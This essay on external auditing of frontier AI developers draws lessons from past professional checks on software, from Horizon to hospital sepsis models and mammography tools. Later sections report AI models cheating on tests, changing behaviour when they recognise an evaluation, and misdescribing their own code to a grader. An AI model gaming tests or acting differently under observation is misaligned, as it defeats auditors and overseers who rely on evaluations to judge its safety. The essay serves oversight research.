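The first audits will probably begin before any of these state rules apply. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a White House accord on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House has been weighing whether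 to make the framework binding.

The accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) makes this criticism in *Schellman CEO* and warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule requiring accredited assessors, but her point is correct, and New York's experience with hiring audits supports it.

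No federal law requires audits of frontier AI developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counts three major proposals in Congress as of December 4, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One is a revised version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation". The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

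According to DLA Piper, another draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license private verification organizations for large developers to hire. Government evaluators would not depend on developers for their fees, but Congress would have to fund enough of them at salaries that could compete with AI companies'. Private auditors would be easier to fund, but there is the usual risk that they will be lenient so that developers hire them again. Illinois would accept a federal audit in place of the one it requires if the federal requirements were at least equivalent.

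### Accountants, technical evaluators and government institutes

Three groups are offering to examine AI companies, and each lacks something the others have.

Accounting and assurance firms know how to test whether an organization follows its own procedures, document the evidence and sign an opinion, and they have begun adding technical tests. Desai describes a joint product from the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that insures AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on how a company protects its customers' data and systems, with certification under AIUC's own standard for agents, AIUC-1. Testers repeat the technical tests every quarter, which suits software that changes often. An insurer has some reason to test strictly, because it pays when an insured agent causes harm, but it also sells more policies if more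 agents pass. The product is mainly for businesses deciding whether to buy an AI agent, and it doesn't establish whether a frontier developer has kept its safety promises.

Technical evaluators measure what models can do. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, is among the best known. It has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' permission to see anything they have not released.

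Government institutes can test models before public release. In the US, NIST reported in May 2026 that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work.

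| | Assurance firms | Technical evaluators | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at checking | Whether a company follows its procedures | What a model can do and how it behaves | Capabilities that matter to national security |
| Main weakness | Little experience with model safety | Few binding professional standards | Dependence on politics and voluntary agreements |
| Who usually pays | The company under examination | Donors, or the company | Taxpayers |
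| Who usually controls publication | The company | The evaluator and the company, by agreement | The government |

Taxpayer-funded evaluations can still be secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the administration would share its method for vetting new models only with a select group of companies. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test for weapons knowledge could help people misuse a model or help a developer train a model to pass. But outsiders cannot judge whether passing means much without seeing the method.

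### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" could describe a week spent reading documents or a permanent team with access to a company's computers. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his colleagues proposed a scale in *Frontier AI Auditing* to help readers tell such audits apart. Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI audits.

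The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems with limited inside information, which is roughly what the better outside evaluations already do. Levels 2 and 3 widen the audit to the company's practices as a whole and rely less on what the company chooses to show. Level 4 is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Governments might want that much certainty before relying on an international treaty. Brundage and his colleagues recommended level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

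Suppose a company says that it has no model more dangerous than the one it sells. A level 1 auditor could test the model being sold and read internal documents about the others. To reach level 4, auditors would need to confirm that the company had not secretly trained another model, perhaps by monitoring its use of computing power. The methods for this are still immature.

The levels describe how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the company is. A level 3 audit might find serious faults that a level 1 audit could miss. Customers could easily misread the number as a safety grade. Even so, a stated level would help readers of an Illinois audit report, because the Act does not specify how thorough the audit must be.

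### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what outsiders can learn with access to a company's internal data. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own progress, which nobody can measure by testing a released model. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the change to AI helping with the research.

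METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August and concluded that it understated this acceleration. An auditor who checked only procedures might have confirmed that Anthropic wrote the report on time and that the right executives approved it, without discovering that the rate of progress it gave was too low. An Illinois auditor who has to decide whether a company's statements about risk are true will need measurements like METR's.

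However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The concern is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would interest every competitor. But the redactions leave the public with little means of checking METR's conclusion. A second evaluator could check it only if Anthropic granted it the same access. Developers could defend similar redactions under the Illinois Act as protecting trade secrets.

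Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The filing does not show whether METR's work influenced the decision.

### What doctors, psychologists and lawyers do now

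Members of the older professions already help to test frontier models, mostly by supplying expert judgment for tests that AI companies design. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. The benchmark works in four steps:

1. OpenAI assembled 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a message that needs a reply.
2. Physicians wrote criteria for judging the reply to each one, such as whether it tells the user to seek emergency care, and gave each criterion positive or negative points.
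3. The model under test writes its replies.
4. Another language model decides which criteria each reply meets and adds up the points.

The physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria, so a model's score reflects a great deal of medical judgment. OpenAI also compared the grading model's decisions with those of physicians. OpenAI paid for the project and decided what to measure, but it published the conversations and criteria, so independent researchers can run the test on any company's model. Epic's customers received much less with the sepsis model. A high score does not show that patients who use the model do better.

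Psychologists and psychiatrists have done similar work on conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that clinicians had reviewed more than 1,800 of its models' responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from its newer model than from GPT-4o. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of the ratings. OpenAI disclosed this disagreement, but it also selected the conversations, and outsiders could not repeat the study.

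Lawyers and accountants took part in OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and others compared the models' answers with a human expert's without knowing which was which. OpenAI released 220 of the 1,320 tasks. The lawyers helped measure whether a model can do their work, but they did not examine whether OpenAI follows its safety policies.

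Law firms have also supplied questions to an outside testing company, Vals AI. For a February 2025 report, it compared vendors' legal AI tools with human lawyers on tasks such as summarizing documents. The vendors could withdraw after seeing their results, and LexisNexis did.

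## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Eight of the nine cases have a record to compare. The ninth, the laws on auditing frontier developers, is too new to have one. In most of the eight, a small group learned to find faults in the software while the rest of the profession kept relying on it.

| Case | What the profession did | Did it gain the ability to test? | Who found the fault | How long it took |
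|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological test reports | Guidelines, limits on sales, independent reviews | A few researchers and reviewers did | Research psychologists | 4 years from the first national service to an early study with weak results |
| Document search | Public experiments, sampling of discarded documents | A small group did, and others can hire them | Two researchers, for keyword search | Unknown for keyword search; researchers tested predictive coding 3 years before a judge approved it |
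| Software evidence in court | Orders in single cases, draft rules | Rarely, when someone paid for an expert | Opposing experts and journalists | 20 years for Horizon, about 5 for New York's DNA program |
| Invented citations | A duty to understand technology, then rules on verification | No, but any lawyer can check a citation | Opposing lawyers | 2 weeks in *Mata* |
| Sepsis warning | Local testing, a specialist exam, voluntary guidance | Mostly at university hospitals | University researchers | 2 to 3 years from the patients' stays to publication |
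| Mammography software | Pooled records, later a registry for AI tools | Researchers did, single clinics did not | Researchers with the pooled records | 9 years from approval |
| Computerized accounts | A credential, standards, inspections | Yes for clients' systems, unproven for the firms' own tools | A former employee, at Equity Funding | About 9 years from the first invented loans |
| Hiring software | Audits that the city required, with no exam for auditors | Some auditors could, but the law did not demand it | Academics and the state comptroller | 4 months to find missing audits, 29 to the comptroller's review |

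Only the invented citations came to light through practitioners' ordinary work. Avianca's lawyers looked up the cases cited in their opponent's brief, as lawyers normally do. Michigan's nurses and the subpostmasters noticed something was wrong but couldn't establish what.

### Six possible explanations

How easy a test is to run explains only part of why some fields checked their tools more than others. Document search fits this explanation well, since the test is to check a sample of discarded emails. Psychologists had a much harder job. One critic, whom Eyde and colleagues quote, wrote in 1984 that properly validating a computer-written report would mean going statement by statement, through decision rules of "almost incomprehensible complexity". But lawyers still file invented citations, even though no error in the table is easier to check. Nor does difficulty explain why the big British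 audit firms had not measured their tools' effect on audits.

Access to a tool's records best explains the different outcomes of the Horizon cases. The claimants in the Bates lawsuit had Fujitsu's error log, which Seema Misra's defense had lacked. Access explains less about the sepsis model, because every hospital that used it had the data to test it, but hardly any published a test.

An opponent with a motive to object can find errors very quickly, as Avianca's lawyers did. But opponents can only check what they can see, and they care more about winning than about measuring how well a tool works. For *Who needs imagination?*, Lurie and Mulligan (2021) interviewed 20 American legal professionals who design, use or buy document-search tools. They concluded that discovery rules shield lawyers from the tools' failures. One consultant described negotiations over search terms and accuracy measures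 as a chance to inflict the most pain on the other side at the lowest cost.

Those who pay for a tool also have a motive to object to it, but in mammography that motive had little effect. American insurers were still paying extra for the detection software eight years after the first large study found no clear benefit.

Auditing best fits the explanation that checking algorithms takes a specialist role with its own exam and career. The document-search experts Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack needed no special credential to measure recall, which is evidence against the need for an exam. Clinical informatics also has an exam, but there is no evidence that it helps hospitals catch bad tools. The career may matter more than the exam, since computer auditors had steady work.

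The evidence that penalties for blind reliance make people check algorithms is the weakest. The fall in new citation cases during 2026 is the best support for it, though penalties were not the only thing that changed. Document search is evidence against it, because lawyers who sampled the documents they had discarded were mostly trying to save money and satisfy a judge. Fear of blame does affect some people. One of Lurie and Mulligan's interviewees worried more about software than about a human reviewer, because a senior lawyer can blame a contract attorney for a mistake but not a program, though Lurie and Mulligan treat that remark as an exception.

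Scandals mainly produced rules. *Mata* is the best example, because opinions, court orders and statutes followed it. Horizon is a strong counterexample, because the presumption that computers work properly remained in place afterwards.

None of the six explanations accounts for all eight cases. Access to records comes closest to being necessary, but this is almost true by definition, since measuring an error rate requires cases with known answers. Continued testing after the first study probably depended on somebody having a lasting job doing it. Computer auditors had such jobs, as did the researchers who ran the mammography consortium.

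A seventh explanation is who paid the tester. The US Army and the federal personnel office employed the psychologists who compared seven MMPI programs. A federal agency ran the document-search experiments, the National Cancer Institute funded the mammography records, and a state comptroller reviewed New York City's hiring audits. Eyde and colleagues remarked that critics like themselves were doing work that sellers should have done before selling a product. But outside money was not essential, since Kevin Moreland, who ran the blind comparison of test reports, worked for a company that sold them.

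### Rules changed before habits did

The professions changed their written guidance much more readily than their practice. Buyers of test reports did not get much better data after the APA's 1986 guidelines, and lawyers still cited nonexistent cases after the ABA's 2012 comment.

One reason may be that the people who wrote the advice wanted members to adopt the tools. Bert Green recalls in *Guidelines for Computer Testing* that the psychologists hoped to "stimulate orderly, controlled growth" in the field. Lurie and Mulligan found that professional materials in law prepared lawyers to adopt document-search software but did little to help them question it. Even adoption lagged behind the official position. A practitioner who loved predictive coding complained in *National Law Review* (2016) that judges were waiting for lawyers to catch up, four years after Andrew Peck had approved the method.

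In auditing and document search, practice came before the rules. Touche Ross was training computer auditors more than two years before the first American standard on computerized records, and researchers measured the recall of predictive coding before Peck approved its use. Practitioners in these two fields also gained the most skill, probably because people who already do the work know what a rule should require.

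The specialists' skill has not spread far. Lurie and Mulligan also watched 15 hours of training videos, and about three quarters of the market leader's main video covered how to move around the screen. Many interviewees were known as leaders in using the technology, yet suggested the researchers talk to someone else at the firm. One consultant said that "as soon as it's software, nobody questions it". Another said his firm had almost never seen a statistical measure in a search protocol that could survive basic scrutiny. He had a commercial interest in saying so, because he sold that scrutiny, and the study included only 20 interviews. But the interviewees were unusually interested in the subject, so ordinary lawyers probably know less.

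A profession that depends on specialists can still check its algorithms. *Get nothing wrong* (Dubois, Faulconbridge and colleagues, 2022) describes the "technologists" who now run AI tools for law firms, some of them former lawyers and others computer scientists. Firms that adopted two contract-review products compared the software's findings with those of human reviewers and found the software at least as good. An ordinary lawyer could not have organized that test alone, though a firm that has already chosen a product may test it less rigorously than others would.

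The arrangement is riskier when the specialist works for the seller. Lurie and Mulligan found that vendors did much of the teaching and increasingly contracted directly with the law firms' corporate clients, who could then tell their lawyers which tool to use. Auditing's rule on supervising specialists is a better safeguard. Dubois and colleagues also hypothesize that large law firms will find it easier than small ones to employ technologists, which matches what happened with hospitals.

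### Abbott: who controls the task

The sociologist Andrew Abbott argues that professions compete for control of tasks, mainly through abstract knowledge. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes his argument that any occupation can obtain licenses or write an ethics code, but only one with abstract knowledge can redefine its problems, defend them from outsiders and take over new ones, as medicine did with alcoholism.

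Computer auditors support this. They turned programming details into a general idea, the control, which they could apply to any client's system. Accountants kept the right to sign the audit opinion. Dubois and colleagues add that the four biggest accounting firms have used technology to take over some routine legal work, which is the kind of move Abbott's theory predicts.

Abbott's theory fits psychology less well. Psychologists knew more about the theory of testing than any other profession in the table, but companies still controlled most of the evidence. Lawyers hardly competed for the statistical work. Lurie and Mulligan found them content to treat running the software as a technical job for someone else, even though they remained responsible for the result. The theory is better at explaining who does the testing than whether anyone does it.

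### Power: comfort without knowledge

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in the 1990s that audits were spreading through public life partly because they reassure people. Auditors often examine an organization's procedures and records instead of the work itself, so an audit can reassure people without showing them much about that work. Even a rebuttal, *There is no such thing as an audit society*, opens by acknowledging the idea's extraordinary success.

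New York City's hiring audits fit Power's argument very closely, especially the audits based on random scores. The radiology scheme that relies on hospitals' own attestations carries a similar risk.

But other auditors did find problems. For example, federal auditors found faulty programs, and EY found weak controls over Horizon. Power's theory does not explain the Horizon failure well, because the audit produced useful knowledge that never reached the subpostmasters who needed it.

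### Tools that professionals can contest

Frank Pasquale, writing for Nesta, wants professional expertise to guide how organizations use algorithms. His reason is partly political. He told Commonweal that professions at their best give workers some power over a field, so that investors and politicians don't control all of it. In a modest example, Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts after nurses complained. But professionals may share the seller's interests. Clinics collected extra fees for using mammography software, and audit firms advertise their own tools.

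*Shaping Our Tools*, a 2020 chapter by Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan in a book edited by Kevin Werbach, argues that professionals need to be able to *contest* a tool. Disclosing its code may not help someone who can't follow it, and an explanation of one prediction may leave the user passive. A contestable tool would let a professional trace a prediction back to its inputs, record a disagreement and help correct the model. The chapter also recommends that professionals set their own thresholds instead of accepting defaults. Its main example is predictive coding.

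The cases support only part of this. Radiologists could dismiss the mammography software's marks, and hospitals could set the sepsis model's threshold, but they could not tell from this how well the software worked. Document search is already unusually contestable, since lawyers label the examples and can inspect any result. Mulligan's later study with Lurie suggests that this control may even have made lawyers less curious, because it made them think they understood the software.

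Questioning a tool's output one case at a time is useful when the professional can see the right answer. Finding out how often the tool is wrong requires collecting the disagreements and comparing them with what happened later. One design principle in *Shaping Our Tools* calls for attention to a system's combined effects, and the cases suggest that it deserves more weight than the others.

Professionals also need some power over the seller. Pasquale recalls that the US Federal Trade Commission barred firms with mole-checking apps from making health claims without reliable scientific evidence. The APA had no similar power over the companies that sold test reports.

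### How far the comparison can go

Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of six explanations, since there would be 64 possible combinations even if each explanation were either present or absent. Some of the explanations also occurred together. Computer auditing had a famous fraud, a credential, and eventually a law that required the work, so nobody can tell from auditing alone which of them mattered most.

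Hindsight makes the explanations look stronger than they are. Anyone who knows how the Horizon litigation ended will notice the error log, but may overlook cases where someone obtained a similar log and found nothing. The judgments about who gained the ability to test are also open to dispute. For example, document search would rate lower in the table if Lurie and Mulligan's interviewees are typical.

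The evidence is mostly American and British, with Sweden's mammography trial as the main exception. The United States and Britain both have adversarial courts, which may be why opponents and lawsuits exposed so many of the faults. A court that appoints its own expert might have obtained Fujitsu's log sooner, or it might have trusted the Post Office for longer.

The times in the table probably understate how long software faults generally go undetected, because the table includes only faults that somebody found. If a program has been misjudging patients since 1990 and nobody has checked it, the fault has gone undetected for 36 years so far and is not in the table.

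## What the record predicts for outside scrutiny of advanced AI

Illinois is the best place to test whether the older cases help predict how audits of frontier AI developers will turn out. Audits become compulsory there in January 2028, and the first reports should be public by mid-2029. The percentages in this table are judgments, because nobody can calculate a probability from eight hand-picked cases.

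| Prediction | Confidence | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The first Illinois reports will cover paperwork and procedures more than the behavior of models | 85% | By June 30, 2029, most published reports base at least half of their findings on tests that the auditors ran themselves |
| No report in that round will find a serious breach of a developer's own safety framework | 60% | One such finding by the same date |
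| Outsiders whom developers do not pay will expose more serious faults than hired auditors do | 80% | In 2028 and 2029, hired auditors are the first to publish at least half of the serious faults that anyone outside the companies finds |
| A professional exam in auditing frontier developers will open before auditors agree on methods | 70% | Evaluators in several countries adopt a common method with stated error rates before any such exam opens, or neither exists by the end of 2030 |
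| An Illinois audit will lead a developer to change a safeguard | 65% | No developer or auditor has reported such a change by the end of 2030 |

The prediction about paperwork rests mainly on New York City's hiring audits, where most auditors did little more than the law required. Illinois asks auditors to check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. They can do much of that from test logs, minutes and approval forms, which takes less work than repeating the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists audits turning into box-checking among the main dangers.

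The record is mixed on whether auditors will report a serious breach. In the first year of compulsory audits of financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, roughly one in six of the larger companies failed. If six AI developers independently had the same odds, the chance that all six would pass would be (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. But in New York, researchers could not find a published audit in which an auditor had failed a tool. Illinois looks more like New York, because the developer picks the auditor and no public body inspects the auditor's work. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which car owners who could choose their inspector favored lenient ones.

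University researchers, journalists and opposing experts found most of the faults in the older cases. According to Raji and colleagues, the National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face-recognition programs but did not measure differences between demographic groups until an outside audit, Gender Shades, had drawn attention to them. Money may matter less than it did in the Horizon litigation, at least for models on public sale, because anyone with an account can test them. Few outsiders have the access needed to find faults in unreleased models or a company's internal records.

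New York's audits and the clinical informatics exam support the prediction about credentials, since both the auditor's role and the exam were created before there was an agreed way to test the software. Computer auditing is a counterexample, because Touche Ross had a detailed manual nine years before the first CISA exam. ISACA, which runs that exam, already offers a certificate in auditing AI, but one meant for ordinary organizations. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and reports that supporters of AI assurance hope to make it a profession.

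Work on methods has begun too. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance to outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. But participants in a discussion reported by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, had not agreed on which tests evaluators should do first, how much they should publish, or how closely their reports should follow a template.

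The last prediction is the most hopeful. The main evidence for it is Epic's second sepsis model, in which Epic changed several of the features that critics had attacked. The evidence against it includes the Post Office case, where EY warned about Horizon's controls in 2011 and the prosecutions still went on for years.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A sepsis model makes one kind of prediction, which can be checked once the hospital learns which patients had sepsis. A frontier model may write software for one user and answer another's question about chest pain, and no single set of right answers covers both. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, notes that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and hard to foresee how people will use or misuse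 a system.

The failures that matter most are also very rare, whereas sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospital stays in the Michigan study. Suppose an auditor makes 3,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If users made a million similar requests a day, the model could comply with about 1,000 of them. That limit holds only if the auditor's requests resemble the ones that users make.

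Frontier models also change much faster than mammography software did. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and a yearly audit can't keep up with that. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a researcher who writes as peralice, gives one example. Peralice had reported that telling AI models about a test often did not stop them from cheating on it. Four days later, Anthropic's new model behaved differently, cheating in 34% of runs on one task but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agents' behavior. Its predecessor's cheating rate had barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

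None of the older tools could recognize a test. Anthropic's own documentation suggests the problem is growing. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company found that its newest model treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in about two fifths of its simulated safety audits, compared with about a third for three earlier models. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to nearly matching American ones within months.

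A model can recognize a test and still look no safer than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its score substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered the score. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model behaves worse in real use than in tests and adjust for the difference. An auditor could instead compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but would need the company's usage data, which they had as OpenAI employees.

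Volkswagen's diesel cars are one precedent for software that recognizes a test. The company programmed them to cut their emissions only on a test stand, and university researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, recommends a similar approach for AI. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors need to sample a model when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit lab Transluce, objects that sampling past conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen.

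Hospitals had their own records and doctors when they tested Epic's model. In frontier AI, the companies under review have most of the data, computing power and expertise. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. Such experts are scarce, and AI companies also want to hire them. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published a report on California's AI law in November 2026. By then, two contributors to the report had moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

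Independence rules for AI evaluators still miss some conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard does not cover recent jobs or pending job offers at the company being evaluated. An evaluator may also soften a report to be invited back, which no disclosure form would reveal.

### Reasons for optimism

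The people who found the older faults often relied more on knowledge of their own field than on programming. The Michigan team's most important objection to Epic's model was clinical, and government auditors found the Army's shipping error without advanced mathematics. A frontier audit will need the same kind of knowledge. A computer scientist can measure a model's score on a biology test, but a virologist can better explain whether the score would matter to someone trying to make a weapon. The psychiatrists and physicians who reviewed OpenAI's models did not always agree, so auditors would need several experts for each question.

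For many tasks, testers can also evaluate AI models far faster than they could evaluate older tools. Fenton's mammography study took years, while peralice published results on a new model within days of its release. The rapid turnover of models is therefore less of an obstacle, since auditors can save a set of tests and run them on each new version, though they would have to keep revising the tests as models learned to recognize them.

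AI can do some of this work. In the legal research described earlier, an AI agent caught every nonexistent case in a set of altered briefs. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to analyze or summarize material too sensitive for a company to show auditors directly. Automated checks can also correct a human tester. When a grader marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating, peralice skimmed the model's explanations and suspected a fault in the grader. On closer inspection, the grader was right, and the model had misdescribed its own code. But a model used to test another model may miss the same problems, so auditors would still need to check a sample by hand, as lawyers do with discarded emails.

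Audits of a company's conduct need less technical skill than audits of a model. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a toolkit for outside assessors that includes a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each of those people, and a scale for rating how well the organization followed good practice. An accountant or an experienced investigator could learn to use most of it, and could find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised, who saw the results and whether anyone overruled a warning.

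Such an audit is more useful than people tend to think. An outsider with the right to interview staff could have discovered Horizon's error log and the remote changes to branch accounts without reading any code. So the Illinois audits could expose a serious deception even if the prediction about paperwork proves correct.

There are also few companies to examine. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts about five frontier labs and suggests that government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a private evaluation industry built from scratch. Most hospitals lacked the staff to test a sepsis model properly, but one strong team could examine all of these labs, and any fault it found in a general-purpose model would be useful for all of that model's users to know about.

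### Which proposals have support

Raji and colleagues call lack of access the most serious weakness of AI auditing, and the Horizon litigation strongly supports them. They also describe how the National Institute of Standards and Technology protects trade secrets in its face-recognition tests. Companies run their models through a special interface, so the institute can measure errors while the models stay secret. Documents alone may not be enough. Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Access also achieves nothing unless someone uses it well, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. For example, few hospitals made good use of their access to Epic's scores.

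In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with a right to publish and access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. This would solve much of the access problem, but Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that it was a recipe for "cultural capture", because auditors would befriend the people they were judging. The evidence for this concern is fairly strong. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits that found inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. Rotating auditors is the usual answer, but the evidence for it is mixed because a new auditor knows less about the company.

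Legal protection for outside researchers has less support in the eight cases, but it may matter more for frontier AI. ProPublica could test COMPAS with public records, but a researcher who tests a frontier model usually has to accept the company's terms of service and risks losing the account. Raji and colleagues report that New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising system received a cease-and-desist order. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbor" that would protect good-faith research from legal action if the researchers followed established practices. It would take little effort to adopt, and it would be more valuable if, as predicted, independent outsiders find most of the faults.

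The best experimental evidence concerns who pays auditors. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year randomized trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central pool instead of by the companies they inspected. The historical cases support this too, since public money paid for several of the best tests. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, take the first steps. That would stop a single company from rewarding a lenient auditor, but if the companies jointly controlled the fund, they could still withhold money from a strict one.

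The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single independent body to handle both funding and accreditation. It argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on evaluators the companies choose. That claim is overstated, because government institutes also test some models, but it accurately describes the Illinois audits.

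Accreditation has better support than licensing. Studies of stricter licensing for accountants, dentists and teachers found little or no clear improvement in quality. In the survey by Raji and colleagues, every scheme in which the audited party chose and paid an outside auditor also required accreditation. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors but has no accreditation. Brundage and colleagues want both accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. There is some evidence for such a body, since Raji and colleagues cite a study in which PCAOB inspections improved audits. Training can help too. Food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and in a randomized trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

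The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) accompanies a set of eight factors that the group considers necessary for effective assessment. The group warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York's hiring law, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much. Illinois raises the same concern about scope, because the audit there largely takes the developer's own safety limits as given.

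*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), supports California's approach, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the state checks their claims. Trusting companies in this way has a poor record, judging by Epic and most sellers of psychological test reports. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to get better at assessing models and to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

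The role of Fujitsu's error log in the Horizon case strongly supports the use of incident reports. They are useful only if staff write them at the time and outsiders can see them. Discussing a federal bill in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) similarly argues that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time. Raji and colleagues would also put every audit report in a register, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved applicants. New York never did this, which made its audits hard to find. Illinois could set one up at very little cost before the first reports arrive.
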